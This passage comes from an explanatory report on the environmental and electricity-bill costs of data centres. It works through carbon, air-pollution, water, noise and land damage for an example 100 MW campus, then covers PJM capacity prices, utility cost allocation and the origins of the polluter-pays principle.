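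Methane leaks from gas wells and pipes also warm the climate. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid assume that 2.3% of the methane leaks, yet this raises their totals for gas by less than 1%, apparently because they entered 0.023 in a formula that needs 2.3. Burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a 2.3% leak rate, about 23 kilograms of methane escapes for each tonne burned. Methane has about 30 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over a century, so the leak adds the equivalent of about 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 25%. This raises the emission factor for gas from 0.40 to about 0.50.

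### Clean-power contracts

Technology companies buy more renewable power through long-term contracts than any other corporate buyers, according to the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). These contracts let a company report very low market-based emissions from a data centre on a grid that burns gas, because the usual accounting rules base that figure on the power the company has contracted to buy. Its location-based emissions depend on the local grid.

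Suppose the owner of the example campus buys the whole output of a 400 MW solar farm. If the farm produces a quarter of its maximum output on average, it generates 876,000 MWh a year, exactly what the campus uses, and the owner can report market-based emissions of zero. On a sunny afternoon the farm might produce 400 MW while the campus uses 100 MW, and the rest goes to other customers. At night the farm produces nothing, and the campus uses electricity from other power plants on the grid, including any that burn fossil fuels.

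If the developer would have built the farm without the contract, the contract changes the company's reported emissions but not actual emissions. If the farm was built because of the contract, and its afternoon surplus replaces as much gas power as the campus uses at night, the net effect on emissions could be close to zero. Determining which case applies involves the same difficulty as estimating the but-for share of a tax exemption. Companies have also signed contracts with existing nuclear plants, but these add no clean power unless the plant would otherwise have closed or produced less.

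### The carbon damage of the example campus

At an assumed 0.35 tonnes per MWh, roughly the US average, the calculation for the example campus is:

- 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh a year
- 876,000 MWh × 0.35 = about 307,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide
- 307,000 tonnes × $190 = about $58 million of damage a year

The $190 is a social cost of carbon, an estimate of all the present and future damage from one more tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published it in 2023. A federal estimate from 2021 was about $50. Part of the difference comes from the discount rate, which converts future damage into today's money. At 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today, and at 2% it counts as about $14.

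The table changes one assumption at a time. The two Texas factors come from *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (Eslami, 2025).

| Assumption | Tonnes a year | Damage ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 307,000 | 58 |
| Texas grid average (0.43 tonnes per MWh) | 377,000 | 72 |
| Parts of Texas where coal plants run (0.55) | 482,000 | 92 |
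| All extra power from gas (0.40) | 350,000 | 67 |
| The same, with methane leaks (0.50) | 438,000 | 83 |
| All extra power from coal (0.93) | 815,000 | 155 |
| $50 per tonne instead of $190 | 307,000 | 15 |
| Average draw of 55 MW, not 100 MW | 169,000 | 32 |
| New clean power cancels half the emissions | 153,000 | 29 |

Developers usually announce a data centre's capacity, which is more than it draws on average. Muller assumes that data centres use 55% of their capacity, so the 55 MW row corresponds to an announced 100 MW site. Treating the full 100 MW as constant use could give an estimate nearly twice the true damage.

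The price per tonne affects the estimated carbon damage more than most plausible changes to the grid do. At $190 a tonne, the damage is well above the $36 million a year that the owner saves in sales tax, and at $50 it is less than half that saving. The two are equal at about $117 a tonne.

Carbon damage is the least local of the costs. A tonne of emissions has the same effect on the climate whether a power plant releases it in Virginia or in India, and people elsewhere and in later generations bear most of the harm. A state that considers only its own residents would therefore count very little of the $58 million. The IEA expects emissions from the world's data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be only about 2% of all emissions from electricity.

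Eslami forecasts that data centres in Texas will emit 170 to 205 million tonnes a year by 2030 if nothing is done to reduce their emissions. That looks far too high, since it is about half of what the IEA expects from data centres worldwide in 2035. The forecast relies on utilities' lists of proposed projects, which implied 39 gigawatts (GW) of new demand even after the grid operator halved them. Constant demand of 39 GW would amount to about 340 TWh a year, more than half of what Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use in the entire country.

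### How researchers put a price on air pollution

Power plants that burn coal or gas also release nitrogen oxides, and coal plants release sulphur dioxide. These gases can turn into fine particles (PM2.5) in the air. The particles are small enough to reach deep into the lungs, and they raise the risk of asthma, heart disease and early death. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates this harm for US data centres with COBRA, the EPA's simplified model for such studies.

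COBRA takes the tonnes of each pollutant that a source emits and estimates how far the wind carries them. It then calculates how much the concentration rises in each county, how many more people become ill or die, and the monetary value of those illnesses and deaths. Suppose a county has 10,000 deaths a year, and power plants serving data centres raise its average PM2.5 by 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre (the federal limit is 9). COBRA estimates that an increase of one microgram per cubic metre raises the death rate by about 0.6% at the low end and 1.1% at the high end, so the increase in this county would cause about 0.6 to 1.1 extra deaths a year.

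The last step uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. At that value, the pollution in the example does $6 million to $11 million of damage a year. Nobody can identify the person who died. Even a very small rise in concentration produces a large total when millions of people breathe the air.

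Han and colleagues first published their study in December 2024 as *The Unpaid Toll*. It projected about 1,300 deaths a year by 2030, the midpoint of a range from 940 to 1,590, according to Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*. A second version followed in October 2025, the one cited in the American Lung Association's *SOTA 2026 Data Center Factsheet* (2026). The current version has the new title and these results:

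| Year and scenario | Electricity (TWh) | Deaths | Health cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 | 6.7 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 | 11.7 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 | 20.9 |

The revised study's estimate comes close to the original 1,300 deaths only if demand grows fast. Smith and colleagues now expect demand of 464 TWh in 2028, about halfway between the two scenarios, which would put the health cost at roughly $17 billion. Han and colleagues call the national impact modest. In 2023 it was 1.3% of the health damage from all US fuel burning outside vehicles.

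Muller's estimate of the harm from air pollution is lower still, at $4.6 billion for 2025, although it covers more electricity. That is about $18 per MWh, compared with $35 for the power plants in Han and colleagues' study. Muller uses the sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions that plants reported for 2025, while Han and colleagues use projections that include regulations only up to May 2018. Muller also counts only deaths from particles, while Han and colleagues include ozone and non-fatal illnesses. The newer emissions data are a good reason to prefer Muller's figure, though leaving out illness makes it somewhat too low. The example campus would cause about $16 million of damage a year by Muller's estimate and $31 million by Han and colleagues'.

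### Who breathes the pollution

The effects of air pollution are more local than those of carbon emissions, but the people harmed often live far from the data centre. Some of the worst-affected counties in Han and colleagues' study are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply electricity to data centres in Virginia. The highest county cost is roughly $330 per household a year, about seven times the national average of $47. Clean-power contracts do little for these households, because a solar farm in another region does not stop the coal plant near them from running.

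The damage from the example campus therefore depends heavily on which grid supplies it. The next table scales Muller's state averages to the campus's electricity use, with carbon valued at about $190 a tonne.

| State | Carbon damage | Air pollution damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 51 | 7 | 58 |
| Texas | 67 | 11 | 78 |
| Virginia | 65 | 16 | 81 |
| Georgia | 79 | 12 | 91 |
| Ohio | 86 | 27 | 114 |
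| Iowa | 97 | 36 | 133 |

*Amounts in $ million a year; rounding affects some totals.*

These differences also affect how much harm a tax incentive does. An exemption that moves the campus from Oregon to Iowa adds about $75 million of damage a year, and one that moves it from Iowa to Oregon prevents the same amount. An exemption in Iowa causes the full $133 million only if nobody would have built the campus anywhere without it.

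### Backup generators

Virginia's data centres have permits for about 8,000 backup diesel generators, an average of 54 per site. JLARC concluded in 2024 that the generators were a small part of Northern Virginia's air pollution, producing less than 4% of the region's nitrogen oxides and 0.1% or less of its particles and carbon monoxide. Most operators had no more than two short power cuts per site in two years, so the generators ran mainly for tests. In 2023 they emitted only 7% of what their permits allowed. The region's air quality had improved while the industry grew, because cars and other sources became cleaner.

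Han and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the generators cause 13 to 19 deaths and $220 million to $300 million in health damage a year. They assume the generators emit 10% of the permitted amount. At JLARC's figure of 7%, the cost would be about $150 million to $210 million. The two findings are compatible, because a small share of a region's pollution can still do substantial harm when millions of people live there. Loudoun County has many data centres but ranks only tenth in cost per household. Fairfax City ranks first, and three Maryland counties are in the top five.

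JLARC was less certain about the effects close to a site, because air monitors measure regional conditions and no other kind of development puts so many diesel generators in one place. Virginia's environmental agency had just begun a three-year study of emissions near data centres. A long regional power cut would cause much more pollution than normal operation. If all data centres in Northern Virginia emitted as much as their permits allow, they would release over 9,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about half of what all sources in the region normally emit in a year.

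Eslami is more worried about Texas, where testing generators at a large data centre could release about 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. The study assumes that each generator runs for 50 to 150 hours a year even without a power cut. The tests that Virginia operators described to JLARC add up to 3 to 10 hours, so the Texas figure may be several times too high. Eslami's stronger argument is that Texas generally lets operators install emergency generators without modelling how their exhaust spreads, and considers each site separately. Neighbouring data centres can therefore each meet the rules without anyone calculating their combined effect, even in Dallas–Fort Worth, which already violates the federal ozone standard.

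### On-site gas turbines and other changes since 2024

JLARC's findings concern generators that hardly ever run. Since then, developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly have turned to on-site gas turbines. Kauf puts the US pipeline of such projects at 47 GW. The IEA found that construction or land clearing had begun on only about a fifth of them, and it expects 15 to 27 GW to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

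Unlike emergency generators, these turbines run around the clock, as EESI's *data centers are hotbeds of health risks* points out. Diesel is much dirtier per MWh, but running time matters more. With the emission factors in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's review, 100 MW of diesel generators running for 20 hours a year would release about 30 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. Gas equipment supplying 100 MW all year would release about 290 tonnes. (The factor for gas comes from small boilers without pollution controls, so the comparison is rough, and modern controls can remove most of the nitrogen oxides.)

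On-site plants also make the national estimates less reliable, because Muller and Han and colleagues assign each data centre the average pollution of its regional grid. Turbines next to a neighbourhood can expose people to much more pollution than that average, and *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) describes a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines. Kauf looked at 21 large AI sites that firms are now building in the country, and all but two have a city of 100,000 people or more within 65 km.

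Federal rules have become looser as well. The EPA has clarified that data centres may run backup generators for up to 50 hours a year to support the grid outside emergencies, if their air permits allow it. As JLARC described them, most of Virginia's permits do not allow it. In other states the change could multiply the hours that generators run. Business Report's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from US data center surge* describes another change that could let companies start building before regulators approve their air permits. News From The States reports that the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, lists more than 30 federal actions that it says increase health risks as data centres grow. The group's health figures match those of Han and colleagues, so they are not separate evidence of harm.

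Growth alone could make JLARC's conclusions out of date. According to Muller, planned data centres in Virginia would use 75 TWh a year, compared with 46 TWh for those operating in 2025. In California, the health damage from data centres tripled between 2019 and 2023 and could rise by another 72%, to $266 million a year, by 2028, according to Next 10's *California data center emissions tripled from 2019 to 2023*. That would still be a small part of the national total.

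### Water

Water statistics use two measures that are easy to confuse. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river or aquifer, and consumption is the part the user does not return, usually because it evaporates. A power plant with once-through cooling withdraws a lot of river water but returns nearly all of it, somewhat warmer. A cooling tower withdraws much less but consumes most of what it withdraws.

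Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Evaporative cooling removes this heat by evaporating water, while dry cooling uses fans and chillers, which need little water but more electricity. Switching from evaporative to dry cooling therefore reduces water use on site but may increase water use and emissions at power plants.

Power plants account for most of the water consumed in running data centres. In its 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed about 17.4 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion. Estimates of water consumption at power plants vary widely, partly because some include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. At these average rates, the example campus would consume about 86 million gallons a year on site and about a billion at power plants, which may be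 in another river basin.

JLARC found that most data centre buildings in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, about 6.7 million gallons a year, and some used less than a typical household. The whole industry used about 2.1 billion gallons in 2023, over a third of it treated wastewater, and accounted for less than 0.5% of the state's withdrawals. But 11 buildings used more than 50 million gallons each, including one that used 243 million, and together they used more than a third of the industry's total. The typical building is therefore a poor guide to how much water a large site with evaporative cooling uses. JLARC also counted buildings separately, and a campus can have several.

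The statewide figure of 0.5% hides large local differences. At the six water utilities that JLARC examined, data centres accounted for between 0.2% and 21% of water use, not counting treated wastewater. A utility that draws on a small river or a limited aquifer can run short even if the state has plenty of water overall. Virginia's environmental agency checks whether a river or aquifer can sustain a withdrawal, but there is less oversight of how a community divides the water between data centres, homes and other businesses.

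Yearly totals can also hide a shortage. If the example campus uses its 86 million gallons only on the 90 hottest days of the year, it needs almost a million gallons on each of those days. That is four times its average daily use over the year, and it comes when households use the most water and rivers are low. The utility has to build enough pipes and treatment plants to meet that demand. Staff at Virginia's utilities told JLARC that data centres pay their fair share of such construction, and where they do, it is not an external cost. Harm to a river, or to a town that can no longer allow new houses, may still be an external cost. Muller's damage estimates leave water out, and a single national price for it would be misleading because a gallon is worth far more in a dry place than in a wet one.

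### Noise

Cooling fans and chillers run day and night, and nearby residents describe the sound as a drone or hum. Some told JLARC that it gave them migraines, disturbed their sleep or kept them out of their gardens. Their accounts do not prove that the noise caused their health problems. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that research on data centre noise consists mostly of measurements at single sites, but research on other kinds of constant noise links it to poor sleep and heart disease.

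Noise is the most local environmental cost of data centres. By 2024, at least 15 data centres in Virginia, about 10% of the state's operating sites, had caused noise complaints. Distance from homes solves much of the problem, but 29% of the state's data centre properties are within 200 feet of land zoned for housing.

Noise at the sites that caused complaints measured 40 to 59 decibels, while local limits in residential areas are usually 55 or 60. Most of these limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which reduce the contribution of low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. A pure 100-hertz hum at 65 decibels registers as about 46 dBA, but as almost 65 on the C-weighted scale, which keeps most of the low frequencies. Low-pitched sound also passes through walls more easily, so residents can hear it indoors even when the reading outside is legal.

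Simple limits also ignore duration. In 1974 the EPA recommended a day-night average of no more than 55 dBA outdoors to prevent annoyance. This average adds ten decibels to sound at night. A two-hour party at 50 dBA has a day-night average far below 55. A data centre at a constant 50 dBA has a day-night average of 56, so it exceeds the EPA's recommendation while meeting a local limit of 55.

Virginia law limits the civil penalty for violating a noise ordinance to $500, a negligible sum for the owner of a billion-dollar building. Residents of Great Oak, a neighbourhood in Prince William County, first reported the noise from a nearby data centre to the police in May 2022, and some were still waiting for a satisfactory solution in October 2024.

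JLARC found no evidence that data centres had lowered the value of nearby homes, but it relied on interviews, and Northern Virginia's housing shortage left buyers with little choice. The rise in house prices that Bahar and Wright found is an average for whole counties, so it does not show what happened to houses within hearing distance of a data centre.

### Land

JLARC found that Virginia's operating data centres occupy an area equal to only 1.4% of the farmland the state lost between 2017 and 2022. But in Loudoun and Prince William counties, data centres accounted for 20% to 30% of the land developed from 2013 to 2021. Some of that land would probably have become housing or warehouses anyway, so data centres are not responsible for the loss of all those fields and woods.

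The roofs and car parks of a large data centre stop rain from soaking into the ground, which can increase flooding and carry pollution into streams. Warehouses and shopping centres have the same effect, and Virginia requires all such sites to control their runoff. Developers must compensate for significant damage to wetlands, but state and federal rules do not require them to replace lost farmland or forest. Building a large campus can take up to seven years, with heavy lorries on local roads for much of that time.

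A data centre also needs land elsewhere for its electricity. Conservation experts told JLARC that solar farms were the main threat to Virginia's farmland and undeveloped land. At roughly six acres per megawatt, a 400 MW solar farm, enough to match the example campus's yearly electricity use, would cover about 2,400 acres. A solar farm contracted to reduce the campus's carbon emissions could therefore take up far more land than the campus, perhaps in a county that receives none of the tax on the campus's servers.

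## Electricity bills and what it means to pay one's own way

A data centre's electricity use can cost other people money in three ways. The power plants that supply it pollute the air. Its demand can raise the market price of power for every buyer. A utility may also charge other customers for lines and plants it built for the data centre, which is known as cost shifting. Residents often complain about all three at once, but a company could end cost shifting without addressing market prices or pollution.

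### Price rises and pollution

Suppose customers in a region buy 1,000 MWh of electricity in an hour at $50 per MWh. Data centres then start buying another 100 MWh, and the price rises to $60. The earlier customers pay $10,000 more for the hour, and the owners of the power plants receive that $10,000. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that works only through prices. It moves money from buyers to sellers but doesn't make the region poorer. If smoke from the plants does $10,000 of damage to people's lungs, the region is poorer, because nobody gains a matching $10,000.

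A higher price also encourages customers to save power and investors to build plants, which should bring the price down again. A tax designed to prevent every price rise would stop some people from buying electricity they value more than it costs to produce. On this view, a household has no more claim against a data centre than a tenant has against newcomers who push up rents.

Households can still have a fair complaint. Few of them own power plants, and poorer families spend more of their income on electricity. The price rise does little good if it fails to bring new supply. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) argues that investors are reluctant to build plants because nobody knows how much data centres will grow and because the market's rules may change. PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. A state that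 waived $180 million of tax to attract a campus can hardly call the higher bills an ordinary market outcome, unless the campus would have joined the same grid anyway.

### How a utility divides its costs

Regulators deal with cost shifting through a rule called cost causation, under which each class of customer pays the costs it causes. A utility adds up its costs for the year, including part of what it spent on each plant and line. It groups customers into classes, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. It divides much of the cost of plants and major lines by how much power each class draws at the busiest times, because demand at those times determines how much the utility has to build. A state regulator reviews the division and approves the rates.

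Suppose a utility has $100 million a year of these costs and supplies 1,000 MW at peak, half to households and half to businesses. Each megawatt costs $100,000 a year, so households pay $50 million. The operator of the example campus then requests 100 MW.

| Situation | Total cost | Campus pays | Households pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campus | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Campus uses spare capacity | 100 | 9.1 | 45.5 |
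| Campus needs a new plant and line, and all customers share the cost | 130 | 11.8 | 59.1 |
| Campus pays for the new plant and line itself | 130 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Utility builds them, but the campus never opens | 130 | 0 | 65.0 |

*Invented figures in $ million a year. Businesses other than the campus pay the same as households.*

If the utility has spare capacity, the campus helps pay for it and households save $4.5 million. If the utility has to spend another $30 million a year, it charges the campus $11.8 million under the usual method. Households then pay $9.1 million more than before, even though the campus pays the same per megawatt as everyone else.

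Whether this counts as cost shifting depends on what "the costs it causes" means. The campus pays exactly what it owes based on its share of peak demand, but $18.2 million less than the extra cost of serving it. The extra cost seems the better measure when one customer is the reason for a $30 million expense. The usual method, charging by share of peak demand, has a reasonable defence, since a new housing estate also adds to demand and existing customers have no special right to the older, cheaper plants. But a housing estate grows slowly and uses far less power than the campus.

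If the campus never opens, other customers pay its share of the cost. Households pay $15 million a year more than at the start, for a plant and a line that nobody may need. The regulator can refuse to let the utility recover money it spent unwisely, which leaves shareholders with the loss. But if the plant looked sensible when the utility ordered it, customers will usually pay for it through their bills.

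A data centre that does open can cause a similar problem by changing supplier. Virginia lets very large customers buy their power from another company, which leaves the remaining customers to pay for plants the utility built for everyone. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves most of the state's data centres, told JLARC that if every eligible customer left, more than $600 million a year in costs could shift to the others, or about $150 for a typical household.

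### Why Virginia's data centres can pay in full while bills rise

JLARC's 2024 study found that data centres in Virginia were paying their full cost of service but would probably raise other customers' bills. Both can be true because the first finding is about how utilities divided their existing costs, while the second depends on how large those costs will become.

For the first finding, JLARC hired the energy consultancy E3 to independently divide the costs of Dominion and two electric cooperatives among customer classes. E3 assigned 26% of Dominion's generation costs to the class that includes most data centres, the same share as Dominion did. For transmission, E3 assigned that class 18% of costs, compared with Dominion's 16%, and households 53% instead of 55%. JLARC treated these differences as small. They suggest that large customers were paying slightly too little for transmission,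 though rounding may explain part of the gap. Data centres also pay for their own substations, through minimum payments to Dominion or direct payments to the cooperatives.

A Virginia household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. JLARC expects growth in data centres to add $14 a month by 2040 if utilities meet half of the forecast demand, and $33 to $37 if they meet all of it. The $37 figure assumes that Virginia also follows its clean-energy law. These amounts are in 2024 dollars and leave out local distribution charges and some transmission projects.

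The increase would come about in the way described in the third row of the table. Meeting even half of the demand would require 80% to 90% more generating capacity and 36% more transmission capacity by 2040. Data centres would pay much of the cost, but the usual method of dividing costs would spread part of it over all customers. Scarce supply would also raise the price of the power that utilities buy. JLARC thinks building enough to meet the full demand would be very difficult, so $37 is better read as a high case than as a prediction.

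JLARC suggested making data centres a separate customer class and assigning them more of the fixed costs. That would move Virginia towards the fourth row of the table, but it would not protect households from higher market prices. Slower growth in Virginia would not protect them either if the data centres went to other states in PJM. A tax exemption that moves a campus from Ohio to Virginia may therefore change who pays for local lines but have little effect on the regional price of power.

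### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM pays power plants to promise that they will be available when demand is highest. It buys this capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead, using its own forecast of demand. Utilities and other suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to customers.

| Year beginning in June | Price ($ per MW per day) | Yearly cost of 100 MW ($ million) | Extra auction cost due to data centres ($ billion) |
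|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28.92 | 1.1 | no estimate |
| 2025 | 269.92 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| 2026 | 329.17 | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| 2027 | 333.44 | 12.2 | 6.5 |
| 2028 | 325.00 | 11.9 | 6.3 |

The last column comes from PJM's independent market monitor, which estimates what each auction would have cost without data centres. In the latest auction, held in July 2026, data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 38%, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Over four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion, or 46%.

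The yearly amounts fell even though the data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts rose from about 7,900 MW to 21,500 MW. PJM capped the price in the last three auctions, so additional demand could no longer push it up. The lower amounts therefore do not mean that data centres now matter less. The July price was at the cap, and PJM still could not buy enough capacity to meet its reliability standard (PJM, 2026).

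The $6.3 billion is also more than other customers will lose. At $325 per megawatt per day, 21,500 MW of data centres would pay about $2.5 billion a year for their own capacity, leaving other customers to pay roughly $3.8 billion. Some of that will not reach bills, because utilities that own plants both pay and receive the auction price. PJM says some of the cost will also not reach customers whose suppliers have long-term contracts.

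Data centres have already begun to affect bills. From January to July 2026, they added $10.48 to an average wholesale price of $116.53 per MWh, according to the monitor's figures as reported by the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The estimate covers only capacity and excludes any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission charges.

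However, data centres do not explain most of this year's increase. The wholesale price in the first half of 2026 was $38 per MWh higher than a year earlier. Capacity accounted for only about a third of the rise, and the price of electricity itself for about 60%, partly because electricity was extremely expensive in January.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put much of the blame for capacity costs on PJM. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, and estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their estimate and the monitor's could both be right. If prices jump only when demand is high and the model is wrong, removing either cause would save much of the same money.

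### Paying for data centres that do not exist

Because PJM buys capacity years ahead, customers can pay for the capacity to serve a data centre before it is built. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for sites that did not yet exist. If many of them never open, customers will have paid higher prices for demand that never arrived. This is the situation in the last row of the earlier table, but on a regional scale.

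Recent cuts to the forecasts make this a practical concern. PJM first aimed to buy 6,800 MW of capacity for data centres in a separate "backstop" purchase, but the amount could shrink to 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, state consumer advocates and the monitor warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs and asked PJM to postpone its next regular auction, planned for December, until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

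In a 2025 report quoted by the American Public Power Association, the monitor called it misleading to describe these prices as "simply just a reflection of supply and demand". The objection is strongest where the demand is a forecast, because other customers in PJM's auction can pay when a developer overestimates its needs, whereas in an ordinary market the buyer would bear that expense.

Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Several technology companies have pledged to protect households from higher power costs, but Bowring told Utility Dive that they cannot keep this pledge under PJM's current rules. A separate auction would go further than ordinary cost causation, because it would reserve existing plants for existing customers. Economists who regard the price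 rise as a harmless transfer could object to reserving plants this way, but they would have less reason to object to making data centres bear the risk of their own forecasts.

### What happens to prices when demand grows

In the United States, growing demand has not usually meant higher electricity prices. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared price changes in 48 states between 2019 and 2024, using a regression to separate the effects of demand growth, gas prices, renewable-energy rules and other factors. The states with the steepest increases typically had shrinking demand, so their utilities had to recover fixed costs from fewer sales.

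This is weaker evidence about data centres than it may seem, partly because some of the shrinking demand came from rooftop solar panels. Their owners buy less power from the grid, but the local lines cost as much as before. The study also ends in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The relationship it found comes from years when many grids had spare capacity, and it may not hold once that capacity runs out.

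The researchers' laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has since extended the work to 2025 with the consultancy The Brattle Group (2026). They find that average US retail electricity prices rose 29% between 2019 and 2025, but only 3% after inflation. They still find that growing demand tended to hold prices down in recent years, but say it is unclear how far this will continue. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) calls the relationship between demand and prices "mixed and uncertain". Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes recent increases to a mix of causes that varies by region, including gas prices, spending on power lines, storms and wildfires.

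The national pattern and the monitor's estimates are compatible. A new campus can lower bills where a utility has spare capacity, as in the second row of the earlier table, and raise them where new supply is scarce and expensive, as now seems to be the case in PJM. The national average is therefore a poor guide for Virginia or Ohio.

### Ohio's tariff for large data centres

Many utilities are writing special tariffs, which are published sets of prices and conditions, for very large customers. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the data centres around Columbus. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a large new data centre must pay for at least 85% of its contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if it uses less (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It must also show that it can afford the commitment, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels.

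The example campus would contract for 100 MW and pay for at least 85 MW, even in a month when it drew only 55 MW. The minimum payment discourages developers from reserving more power than they need, or from reserving it in several places and building in one. The long contract provides steady income while the utility pays for its lines, and the exit fee recovers part of that income if the developer ends the contract early.

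Suppose the campus in the earlier table never opens but has to pay 85% of its $11.8 million share. Its $10 million a year lowers what households pay from $65 million to about $60 million, but that is still $10 million more than they paid before the campus applied. To protect households further, the tariff would also have to charge the campus for the extra cost of serving it. The campus would then pay 85% of that cost, or $25.5 million, and households would pay about $52 million.

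Twelve years is also short compared with the 20 to 40 years over which utilities recover the cost of plants and lines. If the campus closes in its thirteenth year, other customers take over the remaining payments, unless a new customer wants the capacity.

AEP Ohio delivers power but does not generate it, so its tariff mainly protects customers from paying for unused lines. The tariff does not stop data centres from raising PJM's capacity price. Bills for AEP Ohio's residential customers rose by $27 in June 2025, when the higher capacity price took effect. Faivre and Cen attribute the increase partly to demand from data centres.

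### Federal rules on connecting large customers

States regulate the rates customers pay, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission. Large data centres often connect directly to transmission lines, so both levels of government have an interest in the terms of connection.

In April 2026, FERC continued its work on a national rule for these connections and told PJM to rewrite its plan for data centres that share a site with a power plant, according to Energy Central, an industry website. Shared sites are contentious because a data centre that takes power directly from the plant may pay less towards the grid, even though it still relies on the grid when the plant stops. It may also take the output of a plant that used to supply other customers.

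Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* describes a political statement that told PJM to make a backstop purchase of new capacity, under 15-year contracts, before October 2026. PJM would charge the cost first to utilities with data centres and then to any others that were short of capacity. The Joint Consumer Advocates object that a supplier with no data centres should not pay for capacity that data centres made necessary. In November the purchase was still only a plan, so PJM's customers still faced the risk it was meant to remove.

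### A full bill can leave pollution unpaid

Cost causation covers only the costs that a utility itself has to pay, such as fuel, plants, lines and any pollution control that the law requires. It excludes deaths from fine particles and most of the damage to the climate.

At average business rates in Virginia, the example campus would spend about $83 million a year on electricity, and Muller's estimate of the damage from generating that electricity is almost as large. Even if the owner paid for every new power line, signed a 12-year contract and bought capacity in a separate auction, the damage would remain unless the power became cleaner.

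Some ways of protecting customers from higher bills could worsen pollution. If the owner follows the monitor's advice and supplies its own power plant, other customers no longer have to pay for capacity to serve the campus. But if that plant is a row of gas turbines near a neighbourhood, residents will breathe the exhaust even though the owner has paid the whole cost of its electricity.

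## The argument that the firms should pay

The usual argument for charging a data centre's owner for its pollution as well as its electricity is the polluter-pays principle, the rule that whoever causes pollution should pay to prevent it or repair the damage.

### Where the principle comes from

Governments first adopted the polluter pays principle because of concerns about trade. Grossman (2006), in *Agriculture and the Polluter Pays Principle*, describes how, as rich countries tightened their environmental laws in the early 1970s, industries that feared the cost pressed their governments for subsidies or for tariffs on imports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which most rich countries belong, wanted to prevent such subsidies and tariffs. Under its *Guiding Principles Concerning the International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972), "the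 polluter should bear the expenses" of the measures public authorities require to keep the environment in an acceptable state. The European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, adopted the principle at almost the same time, according to Meyer (2017), in *The OECD, the European Communities and the emergence of environmental policy*.

The 1972 rule requires less of firms than its name suggests. Suppose the example campus runs on its own gas turbines, which would release 290 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year without controls, and each tonne does $20,000 of harm to people nearby. The law requires equipment that removes 90% of them and costs $2 million a year. The owner satisfies the rule by spending the $2 million, although the remaining 29 tonnes do about $0.6 million of harm. The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) calls this the principle "in a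 strict sense". In the broad sense, which has become more widely accepted since 1972, the polluter also pays for the remaining harm, for a total of about $2.6 million a year.

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is closer to the broad sense. Under its Principle 16, the polluter "should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution". But governments are only expected to "endeavour to promote" this, with due regard to the public interest and to trade, and nobody can sue a firm for ignoring the principle.

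In the OECD's *The Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974), member countries agreed that they should not normally help polluters with the cost of pollution control through subsidies, "tax advantages or other measures". A sales tax exemption for the filters on a gas turbine would be help of this kind, but an exemption for servers is not, because servers don't control pollution. Critics who think the server exemption breaches the principle therefore have to rely on its broad sense, and argue that a state should not cut the costs of a firm that doesn't pay for the harm it causes.

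### Correcting prices and being fair

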